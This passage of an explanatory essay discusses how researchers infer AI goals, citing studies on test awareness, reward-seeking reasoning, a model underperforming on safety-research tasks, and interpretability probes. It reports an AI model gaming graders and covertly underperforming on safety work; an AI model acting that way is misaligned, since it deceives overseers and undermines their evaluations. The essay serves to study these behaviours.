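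The last rival explanation is that the model recognises that it is in a test. Højmark and colleagues show a model choosing what users prefer because it reasons that graders will reward this. They changed models' beliefs through training partly because a model may recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test. OpenAI notes that one of its models mentioned both "the evaluation" and "the training environment" in one piece of reasoning, which makes it hard to tell awareness of a test from an attempt to score well in training.

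A model's written reasoning can also reveal its goal more plainly than its behaviour in ordinary use does. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a user asks a late version of o3 for a random odd number, while a stray block of data describes a grader that rewards even ones. The model reasons that it should give an even number and answers 4. This is good evidence that the grader influenced that answer. But the researchers warn that models can act on such beliefs without writing them down, and that what a model writes often does not match what it does.

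Sometimes a worrying pattern has a simpler explanation than a hidden goal. OpenAI found that its model GPT-6 Astra met about 10 percent of the requirements of a coding task presented as safety research, compared with about 16 percent for a matched task presented as capabilities work. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi reports that OpenAI's Marcus Williams says there is no evidence of a strategy, and that Astra may simply regard the tasks as dubious without wanting to refuse openly. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half, which fits his explanation. The model is failing at the task by the evaluative standard whether it aims to slow down safety research or simply finds the tasks dubious.

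### Looking inside the network

Since different goals can produce the same behaviour, researchers also examine the parts of a network. This work, called interpretability, is mainly a way of finding perspectival functions. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimated that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activity, counted separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi considers this important but warns that it does not mean interpretability will soon be solved.

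Even a complete list of such jobs would not include the network's goal. Suppose researchers found a part of the CoinRun network that responds only to coins. Its job would be to detect coins whether the network used it to find coins, to recognise the end of the level (where the coin always was) or for nothing at all.

Langosco and colleagues found a more surprising example in the real network, which has an "actor" that chooses moves and a "critic" that estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. The critic's estimates help to train the actor, but they did not show where the actor was going. The critic gave the highest values to the end of the level, whether or not there was a coin. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic gave the highest values to the spot just before it, but the actor ran straight through the wall all 114 times that it got there.

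Interpretability can help more when researchers alter the representations they find. A probe, a simple program that reads information from a network's internal activity, may show that a network represents its grader, but not that the network uses this information. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that its model Claude Fable 5 represents environments differently when they are easy to cheat in. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its reward in training fell.

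That experiment shows that the representation has a causal role in earning reward. The strip in a thermostat also helps keep a room warm, but nobody would say that the strip by itself has the goal of keeping it warm. To connect the representation to a goal of the whole model, researchers would need to show that it steers the model towards reward by different routes. For instance, they could change what the grader rewards and check that the model's behaviour changes to match. They would also need to suppress the representation and check that the model no longer adjusts.
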